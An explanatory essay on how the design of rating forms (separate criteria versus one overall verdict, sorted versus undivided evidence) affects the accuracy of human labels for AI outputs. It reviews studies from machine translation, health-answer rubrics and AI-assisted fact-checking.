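# Criterion-by-criterion judgments and the display of evidence in rating AI outputs

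## The question and the four ways to set up a rating task

AI developers pay raters to read a model's outputs, such as a chatbot's answers to questions, and record a verdict, or label, on each one. Labels have two main uses. In evaluation, developers count them to learn how good a model is, or whether a new version beats the old one. In training, developers use them to change the model. The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a second model to predict raters' verdicts, then adjust the original model until its outputs score well with the second one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that biases in the verdicts pass easily into the finished model. AI judges, which are models doing a rater's job, now produce many labels at low cost, but developers still depend on people to establish which answers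 are right.

The quality of the labels depends partly on the form the rater fills in, and its designer has two choices to make. The first is whether to ask for one overall judgment, a single verdict or score for the whole output, or for criterion-level judgments, a separate verdict on each named quality. The second is whether to show the rater's source material as undivided evidence, one body of text that serves every question, or as divided evidence, sorted or highlighted so that each quality has its own part. The question is whether separate judgments and divided evidence each make labels more accurate on their own, or whether separate judgments help only when the evidence is divided to match.

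In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) place both choices in what they call the interface's state, meaning the information a person can see and the measurements the system takes. There is little research on such details. Lambert calls the design of rating interfaces "more of an art than a science".

### A medical answer and three criteria

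Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to manage a ten-week-old baby's fever. The chatbot recommends fluids, light clothing and a common medicine, but doesn't say that a baby this young with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. The case is invented, but *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), in which fifteen physicians assessed chatbots' replies, gives the same omission as an example of a bad answer. A rater has to check the reply against three documents: a guideline on fever in young children, a leaflet about the medicine and a hospital's advice sheet for parents.

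The developer cares about accuracy, completeness and safety. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI summaries for medical searches, defines accurate content as medically correct and hedged where the evidence is uncertain. It defines a complete reply as one that contains what physicians expect, including key steps, caveats and warning symptoms. In this example, a reply is safe if a parent who follows it will not put the baby at risk.

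Every sentence in the fever reply could be accurate, and the reply would still fail on completeness and on safety, for the same missing warning. So criteria can overlap, and one passage of evidence may bear on two of them. (Accuracy as a quality of the chatbot's answer is also a different thing from label accuracy, which is a quality of the rater's work.)

### Four conditions

Crossing the two choices gives four ways to set up the task.

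| | Undivided evidence | Divided evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One overall judgment | Neither | Evidence only |
| Criterion-level judgments | Questions only | Both |

In the "neither" condition, the rater sees the parent's question, the chatbot's reply and the three documents one after another, followed by a single question, "Is this reply acceptable?" The rater has to decide which qualities matter, find the relevant passages and combine everything into one verdict. Scales for overall judgments often combine several qualities in each rating. Lambert gives a sample five-point scale on which a 5 is "correct, clear, and notably helpful" and a 2 is partially correct but confusing or incomplete. The fever reply is correct and clear but dangerously incomplete, so it has no obvious place on that scale.

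The "questions only" screen keeps the same documents but replaces the single question with three, on accuracy, completeness and safety. A list of criteria like this, with rules for scoring each one, is called a rubric. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), Chen, Han and colleagues distinguish analytic rubrics, which score each quality separately, from atomic ones, which turn each criterion into a yes-or-no statement such as "tells the parent to seek emergency care". Separate questions work only if the rater judges each one separately, so instructions often require this. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), the prompt for an AI judge of medical conversations requires a score based strictly on one rubric item, with no general evaluation of the response. Human raters in the "questions only" condition know what to look for but still have to search all three documents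 for it.

In the "evidence only" setup, the rater sees the passages sorted under the headings accuracy, completeness and safety, but still gives one verdict on the whole reply. The headings partly serve as a rubric, because they show the rater which qualities the developer has in mind.

The "both" screen puts each question next to its own passages. The guideline's paragraph on babies under three months appears beside the safety question and again beside the completeness question. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar system for AI judges, in which a model writes criteria from medical evidence it has retrieved and must include a separate criterion for every red flag or contraindication.

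A fair comparison needs the same passages on all four screens. If the sorted version drops half of the guideline, the rater has both less to read and a better order, and we can't tell which one helped. Comparing raters who see evidence with raters who see none is a separate experiment.

The comparison also needs a common label, because one screen yields one verdict and another yields three. The designer can fix a rule in advance, such as accepting a reply only if it passes all three criteria, or can average the criteria. *Demo* (2025), an evaluation of AI answers to clinicians' questions about long COVID, combines three criteria with equal weight into an overall score. Under an average, good marks for accuracy could offset the missing emergency warning, so the choice of rule can change which labels count as correct.

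### Separate effects and the interaction

Medical researchers use the same layout to test two treatments at once and call it a 2×2 factorial trial. Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025) write in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* that an interaction occurs when the effect of one treatment depends on whether people also receive the other. In a rating task, the treatments are separate questions and divided evidence, and the outcome is label accuracy, the share of labels that are correct.

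The effect of separate questions alone is accuracy under "questions only" minus accuracy under "neither". The effect of divided evidence alone is "evidence only" minus "neither". The interaction is:

(both − evidence only) − (questions only − neither)

This number is what separate questions add for raters with divided evidence, minus what they add for raters without it. Swapping the roles of questions and evidence gives the same number.

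The percentages below are invented.

| Invented example | Neither | Questions only | Evidence only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each works only with the other | 70 | 70 | 70 | 78 | (78 − 70) − (70 − 70) = +8 |
| Independent gains | 70 | 74 | 73 | 77 | (77 − 73) − (74 − 70) = 0 |
| Substitutes | 70 | 76 | 76 | 77 | (77 − 76) − (76 − 70) = −5 |

If each change works only with the other, a developer who makes just one gets no gain and might well conclude that the idea is worthless. If the gains are independent, separate questions add 4 points and divided evidence adds 3, whatever the other setting, so the developer can decide on each change separately. If the changes are substitutes, they solve the same problem, and a developer who has made one gains only one point from the other. For example, raters might have been forgetting about safety altogether, and either a safety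 question or a safety heading is enough to remind them.

The values in the "both" column are 78, 77 and 77, which are too close to distinguish these cases on their own. A study that compared only "neither" with "both" would find a gain of 7 or 8 points every time but could not show where the gain came from.

Two claims about the interaction are easy to confuse. The strict claim is that separate questions help *only* when the evidence is divided to match, which requires an effect of zero (or worse) with undivided evidence and a positive effect with divided evidence. The weaker claim is that separate questions help *more* when the evidence is divided, which requires only a positive interaction. If "questions only" in the top row were 73, separate questions would add 3 points without divided evidence and 8 with it. The interaction would be +5, so the weaker claim would hold and the strict claim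 would fail. If only the weaker claim is true, a developer who lacks the resources to sort evidence should still ask separate questions. Neither claim implies that divided evidence helps by itself, or that it doesn't.

Averages can hide these differences. Trials with two treatments often compare everyone who received a treatment with everyone who did not, regardless of the other treatment. In the top row, that method averages effects of 0 and 8, which gives an estimated effect of 4 points for separate questions. Kahan and colleagues warn that this analysis is biased when treatments interact, and that larger interactions produce more bias.

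### Label accuracy and agreement

To measure label accuracy, researchers need a gold label for each item, meaning the label they treat as correct. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind took 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers, obtained gold labels of "accurate" or "inaccurate" from high-quality human raters, and scored other raters by how often they matched those labels. Unassisted raters were right 75.1% of the time on average, while the majority verdict on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. Interpreting an accuracy figure therefore requires knowing whether it describes single raters or a majority vote.

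Gold labels are expensive, and in medicine experts may dispute them. Many studies instead report agreement, which is how consistently raters give the same label to the same item, whether or not the label is correct. Three raters who all overlook the missing emergency warning agree perfectly and are all wrong. Conversely, an AI judge that rated more accurately than the human raters in its group would lower the group's agreement, as *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of grading students' answers, points out.

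The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters match, but it flatters them. The statistician Jacob Cohen, as McHugh recounts, pointed out that people who do not know the answer and guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives the formula as

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the agreement observed and Pe the agreement expected by chance. Say two raters each call 90% of replies safe. By chance alone both would say "safe" on 81% of replies and "unsafe" on 1%, so Pe is 0.82. If they in fact match on 91% of replies, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Agreement that looked nearly complete is halfway between chance and perfection.

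Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for more than two raters. It treats scores as unrelated categories, so a 1 against a 2 counts as a full disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha can give partial credit when scores are close. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), where three people scored a student-policy chatbot from 0 to 2, Fleiss' kappa was lower than alpha on the same ratings for this reason.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. Roughly, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items, with the rest due to differences between raters and to noise. If one rater always scores a point lower than another, this lowers the absolute agreement version of the statistic but does not affect the consistency version. In *Intraclass correlation*, Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019) treat a gap between the two versions as a sign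 of systematic bias.

The number of raters behind a score also matters. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, the intraclass correlation for accuracy ratings in one group of 265 people was 0.31 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average of the whole group. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* describes a common guideline under which values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.9 are excellent.

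### Dividing the output is different from dividing the task

Much of the research that seems to bear on separate questions instead splits the *output* into pieces, such as sentences or claims, and collects a unit-level judgment on each piece. Jain and colleagues rated sentences because good gold labels were easier to collect for sentences than for whole responses. For *K-QA* (2024), a set of real patients' questions, physicians wrote answers that annotators then broke into 1,589 self-contained statements, about eight per answer, some "Must Have" and others "Nice to Have".

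*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much dividing an answer into sentences differs from dividing a judgment into criteria. Six physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions on correctness, relevance and the communication of risks, sometimes rating the whole answer and sometimes one highlighted sentence at a time. Both arms of the study used the same three criteria, so only the unit being rated changed. Rating by sentence raised agreement on correctness from 0.74 to 0.90, on a variant of kappa, but lowered agreement on relevance from 0.71 to 0.32.

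There are good reasons to doubt that results for units carry over to criteria. A rater checking one sentence has less to read and a narrower search than a rater applying three criteria, who has to consider the whole reply three times. Omissions are also difficult because they leave nothing to highlight. The fever reply, for example, contains no sentence about emergency care. Bologna and colleagues found low agreement on the communication of risks in both formats, and suggest that the difficulty is having to reason about what an answer should have included.

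Splitting by unit can also introduce a criterion without stating it. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares AI judges that split the chatbot's answer into claims with judges that split the reference answer. Checking the chatbot's claims against the reference exposes unsupported statements, while checking the reference's claims against the chatbot's answer exposes omissions. The choice of unit is therefore partly a choice between rating accuracy and rating completeness. A study that splits by claim may also divide the evidence at the same time, because each claim calls for its own passage.

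### Four views

No study appears to have run all four conditions on the same items, and people who work on rating have drawn different conclusions from partial comparisons. Some think separate questions are enough, because a rater who knows what to judge will judge it better, even with the source material in one undivided pile. Others think showing evidence is enough, because raters mostly lack facts and will use them well under a single question. A third view is that the questions and the evidence must be divided in the same way, because separate questions alone do little if a rater's general impression of the reply still influences every verdict (the halo effect). A fourth is that no format is best for all labels, and that a format that works for checking a dose may not help a rater notice that nobody told the parent to go to hospital.

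## The case that separate questions are enough

The case for separate questions starts with the fact that an overall score doesn't show which qualities a rater counted or how much weight each one got. Suppose two raters would both give the fever reply 9 out of 10 for accuracy, 2 for completeness and 2 for safety. One gives accuracy 60% of the weight and splits the rest evenly, for an overall score of 6.2. The other gives accuracy only 20% and also splits the rest evenly, for a score of 3.4. Displaying the guideline more clearly would not remove this difference, because both raters have already read it correctly. Separate questions fix the criteria for everyone, and a rule for combining the answers fixes the weights (equal weights give 4.3 for both raters). On this view, separate questions should help however the evidence is displayed.

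Ratings of machine translation suggest that private weights can change a result. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks translation systems by human ratings, and its 2023 English–German contest included a human translation. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared two sets of ratings of the entries. Experts who marked individual errors put the human translation clearly first, while raters who gave each passage one direct score put it in the second group. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the direct scores were more sensitive to fluency and style. Errors of those kinds made up 60% of the ones the experts marked in the human translation.

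Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, considered another explanation for private weights, that people may like overall ratings because these make it easier to bring in appealing but illegitimate criteria. In their experiments, participants rated colleges or job applicants, either overall or one characteristic at a time. For colleges, the combined separate ratings tracked the listed characteristics more closely than overall ratings did, which is unsurprising, since participants had rated those same characteristics. Participants also chose between the colleges in pairs, which provided a more independent check. The separate ratings matched these choices better than the overall ratings did when there were 10 colleges to judge, but not when there were 60. Participants in all three experiments still preferred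 to give overall ratings.

### Averaging several judgments

Separate questions also produce several judgments instead of one, and averaging them cancels some of the errors. For example, a rater may be slightly too harsh on accuracy but slightly too generous on safety. The errors cancel less when they tend to go in the same direction.

Suppose each of k judgments has an error with variance s², and any two of the errors have correlation r. The variance of their sum is k lots of s², one for each judgment, plus k(k − 1) lots of rs², one for each ordered pair of judgments. Dividing the sum by k to get the mean divides its variance by k², so the error variance of the mean is:

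s²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The table gives this variance as a multiple of s².

| Number of judgments | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

With five judgments, the error variance falls to 0.20s² if the errors are unrelated, but only to 0.84s² if they have a correlation of 0.8. The typical size of an error, which is the square root of the variance, shrinks by 55% in the first case and by 8% in the second. When errors are strongly correlated, adding questions helps little, because the variance never falls below rs², where r is the correlation. Three judgments with unrelated errors give a lower error variance than twenty whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

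So the gain depends on the judgments being really separate, and putting three questions on a form doesn't guarantee that. The halo effect can correlate the errors, and so can a gap in the rater's reading. Someone who never finds the guideline's paragraph on babies under three months will probably overrate the fever reply on both completeness and safety.

The formula also has limits. It assumes that a judgment on one criterion is as noisy as an overall judgment, but it might be more or less noisy. It covers only errors that scatter around the right answer, so if every rater is too lenient, the average will be too. It also applies only to averages, so it doesn't cover the rule that a reply must pass every criterion.

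Under that stricter rule, independent errors help screen out replies that fail several criteria, but they also cause good replies to be rejected. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rater judges each of the three criteria correctly 90% of the time, independently. A reply that deserves to pass all three will be accepted only 73% of the time, because one mistaken fail is enough to reject it. The fever reply, which fails on two criteria, gets through only if the rater misses both failures and passes it on accuracy, which happens 0.9% of the time. But if both failures rest on one paragraph, so that a rater who misses one also misses the other, the dangerous reply gets through 9% of the time, ten times as often.

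### Ratings of lectures, presentations and speeches

Psychologists and education researchers have compared separate and overall ratings for decades, mostly by having people rate other people's work. *Distributional Ratings, Judgment Decomposition, and Their Impact on Interrater Agreement* (1990) gives the most direct support for separate questions because it reports accuracy as well as agreement between raters. Participants rated videotaped lectures at three levels of detail, and breaking the judgment into simpler ones raised both agreement and accuracy. Asking raters to estimate how often the lecturer did effective or ineffective things, another popular idea for improving ratings, raised neither.

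This counts against the strict claim that separate questions do nothing unless the evidence is divided to match, since a recorded lecture is continuous. But the lecture was also what the participants were rating. They had no guideline or leaflet to check it against, so they didn't have to do the searching that takes up much of a rater's effort on the fever reply.

The US National Institutes of Health had refused to adopt separate ratings for grant proposals, on the grounds that nobody had tested them on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) did so in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*. At scientific conventions, some participants gave each presentation one overall rating and others rated it on five criteria. The separate ratings were more consistent between raters in four of six sessions, and the difference was statistically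 significant in three of those and across all six sessions combined. A second experiment, with posters, found a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant. These results are consistent with the expectation that an average of five partly independent ratings should be steadier than a single rating, but they concern only consistency.

Other results suggest that the benefit depends on how simple the separate questions are. In Sanchez and Levine's *The Impact of Raters' Cognition on Judgment Accuracy*, 86 people rated their own jobs, either task by task or as a whole. Rating by task generally improved the quality of the ratings when the tasks were less complex than the job. For the fever reply, judging whether it mentions emergency care is simpler than judging whether it is acceptable, but judging whether it is safe may be nearly as hard as the overall judgment.

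Answers to many small questions can also be less stable when raters are under mental load. In *Holistic versus Decomposed Rating Scales*, 303 students completed 160 narrow items and 17 overall ones, sometimes while holding an eight-digit number in memory. Their answers to the overall items were more stable with and without the memory task than their answers to the narrow ones. Raters who have to search three documents while they answer also carry an extra load, but it is unclear whether searching disrupts ratings the way memorizing does.

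Teachers have long had a similar dispute over analytic rubrics and holistic marks, which give an essay or performance one score. Sievers (2023), in *How Reliable is Performance-Based Assessment?*, writes that education researchers still lack a consensus on which is more reliable. One reason may be that criteria differ so much in reliability. AAC&U's *VALUE Research Hub*, a collection of research on assessment in higher education, describes a study of student speeches in which the holistic score had a reliability of 0.63. Reliability on separate criteria ranged from 0.75 for vocal expression to 0.41 for persuasion and 0.23 for word choice. An average across all the criteria could still be more reliable than the holistic score, but a developer who wants to act on one criterion, such as safety, gets only that criterion's reliability.

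### Yes-or-no questions about health answers

*A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) applies the idea to AI outputs. In it, Google researchers describe a method for rating a model's answers to questions about diabetes, obesity and heart disease when the model has a person's own health data. They started with criteria that had complex response options, such as Likert scales, which ask for a rating on several ordered points. They then split these criteria into many narrower yes-or-no questions, which they call Precise Boolean rubrics.

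The full list was too long for people to complete, so the researchers had Google's Gemini model remove the questions that were irrelevant to each query and answer, which made the rubrics "adaptive". Gemini's judgments of relevance matched the majority view of three medical experts 77% of the time.

The results on agreement and time come from human raters, both experts and non-experts. Intraclass correlations were significantly higher with the yes-or-no questions than with Likert scales, and the adaptive version took about half as long as the Likert version. Agreement was as high when Gemini chose the questions as when the experts did.

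The researchers also checked whether the rubrics gave worse answers lower scores. They selected 141 people with confirmed conditions, such as diabetes or high cholesterol, from a study of about 1,500. For each person, a model answered health queries twice, once with the full health data and once with the key measurements removed and an instruction not to use personal data. Scores from the yes-or-no questions were consistently lower for the second answer, while Likert scores showed smaller, inconsistent drops. An AI judge gave all of these scores, so the result doesn't show that human raters would notice the difference.

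This test comes closer to measuring accuracy than the agreement figures do, since the researchers knew in advance which answer should be worse. But they made it worse by removing personal data, which a rubric with several questions about personal data would detect easily. The rubric might do less well with an answer that used all the data and drew the wrong conclusion.

The Likert version already had separate criteria, so the comparison also isn't between overall and separate judgments. The researchers narrowed the questions, added more of them and simplified the answers at the same time. Some of the extra agreement could come from averaging more answers. The filter also adds a risk that high agreement wouldn't rule out. If Gemini dropped the question about emergency care from the rubric for the fever reply, every rater would miss the problem.

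Yes-or-no answers may not be what helped. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS kept the criteria fixed and varied the answer format. Twenty people rated eight texts from four language models, with five people using each format: a five-point score, a yes-or-no answer, a choice between two texts, and a choice of the best and worst of four. The researchers estimated that telling the eight texts apart would take 13 raters with the five-point score and 160 with yes-or-no answers. Two of the five yes-or-no raters wanted an option such as "partly true". With groups this small the estimates are rough, but they suggest that a yes-or-no answer discards information unless the question is narrow enough to have a clear answer.

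All four formats used separate criteria, so Popp and colleagues didn't test whether separating them helps. They also didn't measure label accuracy, but compared the rankings with a computed measure of how closely each text resembled a reference answer. Their interviews are more relevant to the averaging argument. Participants found it hard to tell readability from fluency, or comprehensibility from understandability, and called such criteria circular and redundant. A rater who can't tell two questions apart will probably give both the same answer with the same error, so the average will be little better than either answer alone.

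### Marking errors before scoring a translation

Translation researchers have tested a related idea on a larger scale. When Kocmi and colleagues compared ways of rating WMT entries, the usual choice was between direct scoring, which is quick but noisy, and Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which trained experts mark every error, grade its severity and assign it to a category such as terminology or style. They proposed a compromise called Error Span Annotation (ESA). The rater marks each faulty stretch of the translation as a minor or major error, with a special tag for anything missing, and then scores the whole passage from 0 to 100. The rater therefore makes unit-level judgments just before making an overall one.

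The researchers had raters apply ESA to 12 translation systems and one human translation, using 207 passages from the 2023 contest. They took their reference ranking from the contest's own MQM ratings. ESA ordered 74 of the 78 possible pairs of entries (94.9%) the same way as the reference. A fresh round of MQM did equally well, and direct scoring did clearly worse. ESA raters took 34 seconds per passage, compared with 49 for MQM.

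There is reason to discount the win over direct scoring. The reference was itself an error-marking protocol, so it may have favored other protocols that begin with marking errors. Kocmi and colleagues also ran a check that needs no reference, but direct scoring wasn't compared like for like there, because the direct scores came from the original contest, with different raters.

The ranking of systems is also based on an average over many passages, but a developer who trains a model on ratings needs the individual labels to be right. ESA's advantage on individual passages was slight. On a scale where 1 is perfect correspondence with the reference's scores, the two groups of ESA raters reached 0.23 and 0.25, compared with 0.21 for direct scoring and 0.19 for the new round of MQM.

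Another result counts against replacing the overall judgment with a formula. MQM computes a score by subtracting 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one. Kocmi and colleagues applied that formula to the ESA marks and compared the result with the overall score the same raters had given at the end. The raters' own scores were closer to the reference, both for ranking systems and for scoring passages. This is partly because the formula doubles the penalty when a passage of the same quality is twice as long. A rater may also mark one mistake in two places, and the formula counts it twice.

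Raters also seem to have noticed more than they marked. To check their attention, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. ESA raters marked the planted error 56% of the time, but they gave the intact version the higher score in 86% of cases. MQM raters marked it 76% of the time, and the formula gave the intact version the higher score in 78% of cases.

Raters' weights were less idiosyncratic than we would expect from the argument about private weights. When Kocmi and colleagues looked for the weights that best reproduced the ESA raters' final scores, a major error counted 4.8 times as much as a minor one, close to the formula's 5. That figure pools all the raters, so individuals could still have differed widely. These raters had also just listed the errors, and raters who skip that step might weigh errors differently. On this evidence, it is better to use separate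 judgments to prepare for an overall verdict than to replace it.

ESA also did well without error categories, the part of MQM that most resembles a list of criteria. Raters struggle to categorize errors consistently. When MQM raters repeated their work two months later, they marked an overlapping stretch of text 29% of the time, and both marked an overlapping stretch and gave it the same category only 19% of the time. Any benefit over direct scoring therefore seems to come much more from making raters look for specific errors than from having them name the quality each error damages.

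Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) return to two criteria in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, arguing that a single score hides differences between good systems. They had 13 professional translators mark errors in English–Russian translations and then score accuracy and fluency separately. The scores suggested that the best systems may now surpass human translators in accuracy but remain less fluent, a pattern that one overall score would hide.

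But changing the raters made more difference than changing the questions. Popov and colleagues also had in-house evaluators use ordinary ESA, with its single overall score. These evaluators found 3.34 errors per passage, about five times as many as WMT's raters had found with the same protocol, and spent more than four times as long. Their scores separated the eight translations into six statistically distinct groups, whereas the WMT raters' scores had separated them into only two. The translators who used the two-score protocol separated them into seven, but they were more qualified than the evaluators and spent even longer, so even the increase from six to seven can't be credited to separate questions.

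ESA has since become standard, and *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes it and MQM as the de facto gold standards at WMT. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the ratings released from the 2026 contest contain 561,481 marked errors, none of which has a category. For that contest, WMT (2026) announced a "contrastive" version of ESA, in which raters see several translations of the same text together.

### What stays open about display

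The contrastive version keeps the questions and changes the display, so it partly tests the claim that display doesn't matter. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators rate English–Japanese translations with one to four on the screen at once. The same questions produced different ratings when the display changed. Going from one translation to three reduced the average gap between two raters' scores from 20 points to 17, and the errors marked per passage from 1.9 to 1.5. It also cut the time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. Without a gold label, it's impossible to say whether raters had stopped marking things that weren't errors or had started to miss real ones.

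Zouhar and colleagues, however, changed the number of outputs on the screen and kept the source text the same. A follow-up at Fraunhofer examined how the source text was displayed. Under the original five-point format, raters had to scroll back to the source for each question, and all five raters complained. Many people in the wider study also failed to find the definitions of the criteria, which sat behind a small icon. Raters who never open the definitions still rely on their own ideas of "honesty" or "completeness", even though the form has a separate question for each. In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues kept the source and the output permanently in view, side by side, and made the definitions easier to open. Five new raters then gave slightly more consistent scores, with an intraclass correlation of 0.975 compared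 with 0.965. The redesign also changed the rating scale and the instructions, and raters still used a single source text for all ten criteria.

How far the other results carry over depends on how much material their raters had to search. ESA places each passage of the original next to its translation, which does much of the searching for the rater, so it's debatable whether the evidence counts as undivided. Metwally and McDuff don't describe how their raters saw the health data, so their gain in agreement could belong in either column of the four-condition table. The lecture study most clearly used undivided evidence and reports a gain in accuracy, but its participants had no outside sources to consult.

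## The case that showing evidence is enough

According to the view that showing evidence is enough, most rating errors happen because raters lack the facts or can't find them. Unlike people who rate a recorded lecture, people who rate a chatbot's medical advice often don't have everything they need on the screen. A rater who doesn't know the emergency rule for young babies and doesn't find it in the guideline will pass the fever reply whether the form has one question or three. If most errors are of this kind, good evidence should make labels more accurate even when the form has only a single overall question.

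The simplest support comes from comparing raters who have sources with raters who have none. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each as true or false. The claims were written to fool fact-checkers, and checking each one took at least two sentences from Wikipedia. Participants who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who also saw ten paragraphs from a Wikipedia search were right 73% of the time. Accuracy rose by 14 points even though nobody had split the question or sorted the paragraphs.

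Accuracy could have risen further. The ten paragraphs contained everything needed to judge 81.5% of the claims, so a rater who used them perfectly and guessed on the rest would have scored about 91%. Participants evidently missed or misread some of the evidence, which isn't surprising, since the paragraphs came to nearly 1,900 words per claim and only a few sentences mattered.

Experts can lack facts too. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects. The researchers hid test claims among the real ones and planted errors in four out of five test claims. Working alone, the specialists labeled 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Then, as auditors, they read an AI agent's verdict and rationale whenever the verdict differed from the current label, and decided whether to change the label. After four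 rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy reached 90.9%.

A gain of 30 points is hard to explain unless the specialists had been missing information. But the rationales mixed evidence with argument, and each came with a verdict. A specialist who simply deferred to a good agent would also have improved, so we need a study that separates the evidence from the AI's opinion of it.

### An assistant that checks facts in five steps

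Jain and colleagues did this in their Google DeepMind study of 1,918 Gemini sentences. Each gold label was the majority verdict of three raters with special training in fact-checking. The researchers also trained an AI assistant to check a sentence in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim. Each search returns about five results, with a short snippet from each page.
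3. It selects the most useful quotations from the snippets, word for word.
4. It explains whether the evidence supports each claim, and gives each claim a verdict.
5. It gives the whole sentence a verdict, which should be "accurate" only if every claim is accurate.

In one example, the assistant checked the claim that strawberries provide a significant share of the vitamin C adults need each day. It quoted one page on the daily requirement (40 mg) and another on the amount in 100 grams of strawberries (58.8 mg), then judged the claim accurate.

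The researchers ran the AI assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded any outputs in the wrong format. They took the majority verdict as the assistant's answer and the share of outputs giving that verdict as its confidence. Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for an unassisted rater. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. It therefore makes sense to accept the assistant's verdict on most sentences and send these 280 to people, but those people would be getting help from an assistant that is less accurate than they are.

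Jain and colleagues then recruited ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, and varied what they saw:

- One group had no assistant and did its own research on the web.
- One saw the assistant's search results.
- One saw the search results and the selected quotations.
- Six saw various combinations of the assistant's reasoning (with the evidence behind it), its verdicts and its confidence score.
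- One saw a "debate", meaning two of the assistant's outputs side by side, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

Every group gave a single rating to the whole sentence, and the assisted groups all read warnings that the assistant could be wrong.

On the 280 sentences, unassisted raters were right 67.3% of the time. (A caption in the paper gives 69.3%, but the statistical appendix gives 67.3% more than once, and the separate scores for sentences the AI got right and wrong also average about 67%.) Raters with search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time. This gain of 6 points was statistically significant (p = .023), meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if the evidence made no difference. None of the other eight versions differed significantly from working unassisted. Raters were right 68.7% of the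 time with search results alone and 64.9% with the debate.

There are reasons to be cautious about the 6 points. The researchers compared nine versions with the same baseline. If none of the versions had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the smallest of the nine p-values would still be .023 or lower about 19% of the time. The quotations also did significantly better than only two of the other assisted versions, the debate and the one that combined a verdict with a confidence score. The study better supports the claim that evidence helped than the claim that it helped more than the AI's reasoning did.

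### Over-reliance on the assistant's verdict

The AI's reasoning and verdicts had little effect overall because they helped on some sentences and hurt on others. Over-reliance means following an assistant's output when it is wrong, and so doing worse than without it. To measure it, Jain and colleagues looked separately at the sentences the AI judged correctly and those it judged incorrectly.

| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct on all 280 |
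|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.)

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts together raised their accuracy by 14.7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16.5 points when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right 60.5% of the time, the net gain was about 2.4 points (0.605 × 14.7 − 0.395 × 16.5). Quotations raised accuracy less when the AI was right but did not lower it when the AI was wrong. Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw its overall verdict with a confidence score and no reasoning. When they saw a verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, they did somewhat worse on the sentences the AI got wrong, but not significantly.

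If raters reacted the same way to other sentences, showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict would work better than showing them quotations once the AI was right about 74% of the time. But once it was right more than about 76% of the time, its verdict alone would be more accurate than a single rater who had read it. Showing a rater the verdict would therefore be the best choice only in the narrow range between these figures.

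Si and colleagues had already found much the same with explanations from ChatGPT, which were right about 78% of the claims. On claims where the explanation was wrong, people who read it were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no help and 54% for people who read the Wikipedia paragraphs. People shown both the paragraphs and the explanation were no more accurate than people shown the paragraphs alone. Explanations cut the time per claim from two and a half minutes to about one, which gives a developer who pays raters by the hour a reason to prefer them.

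### Practice and pay

In a later round by Jain and colleagues, search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference to raters' accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences. If raters err because they lack facts, this evidence should have kept helping them for as long as the facts were hard to find. The raters came from the same pool but now had more experience of checking facts, and without assistance they were right on 74.1% of the ratings, up from 67.3%. The assistant's complete output, with verdicts and confidence, significantly lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = .004).

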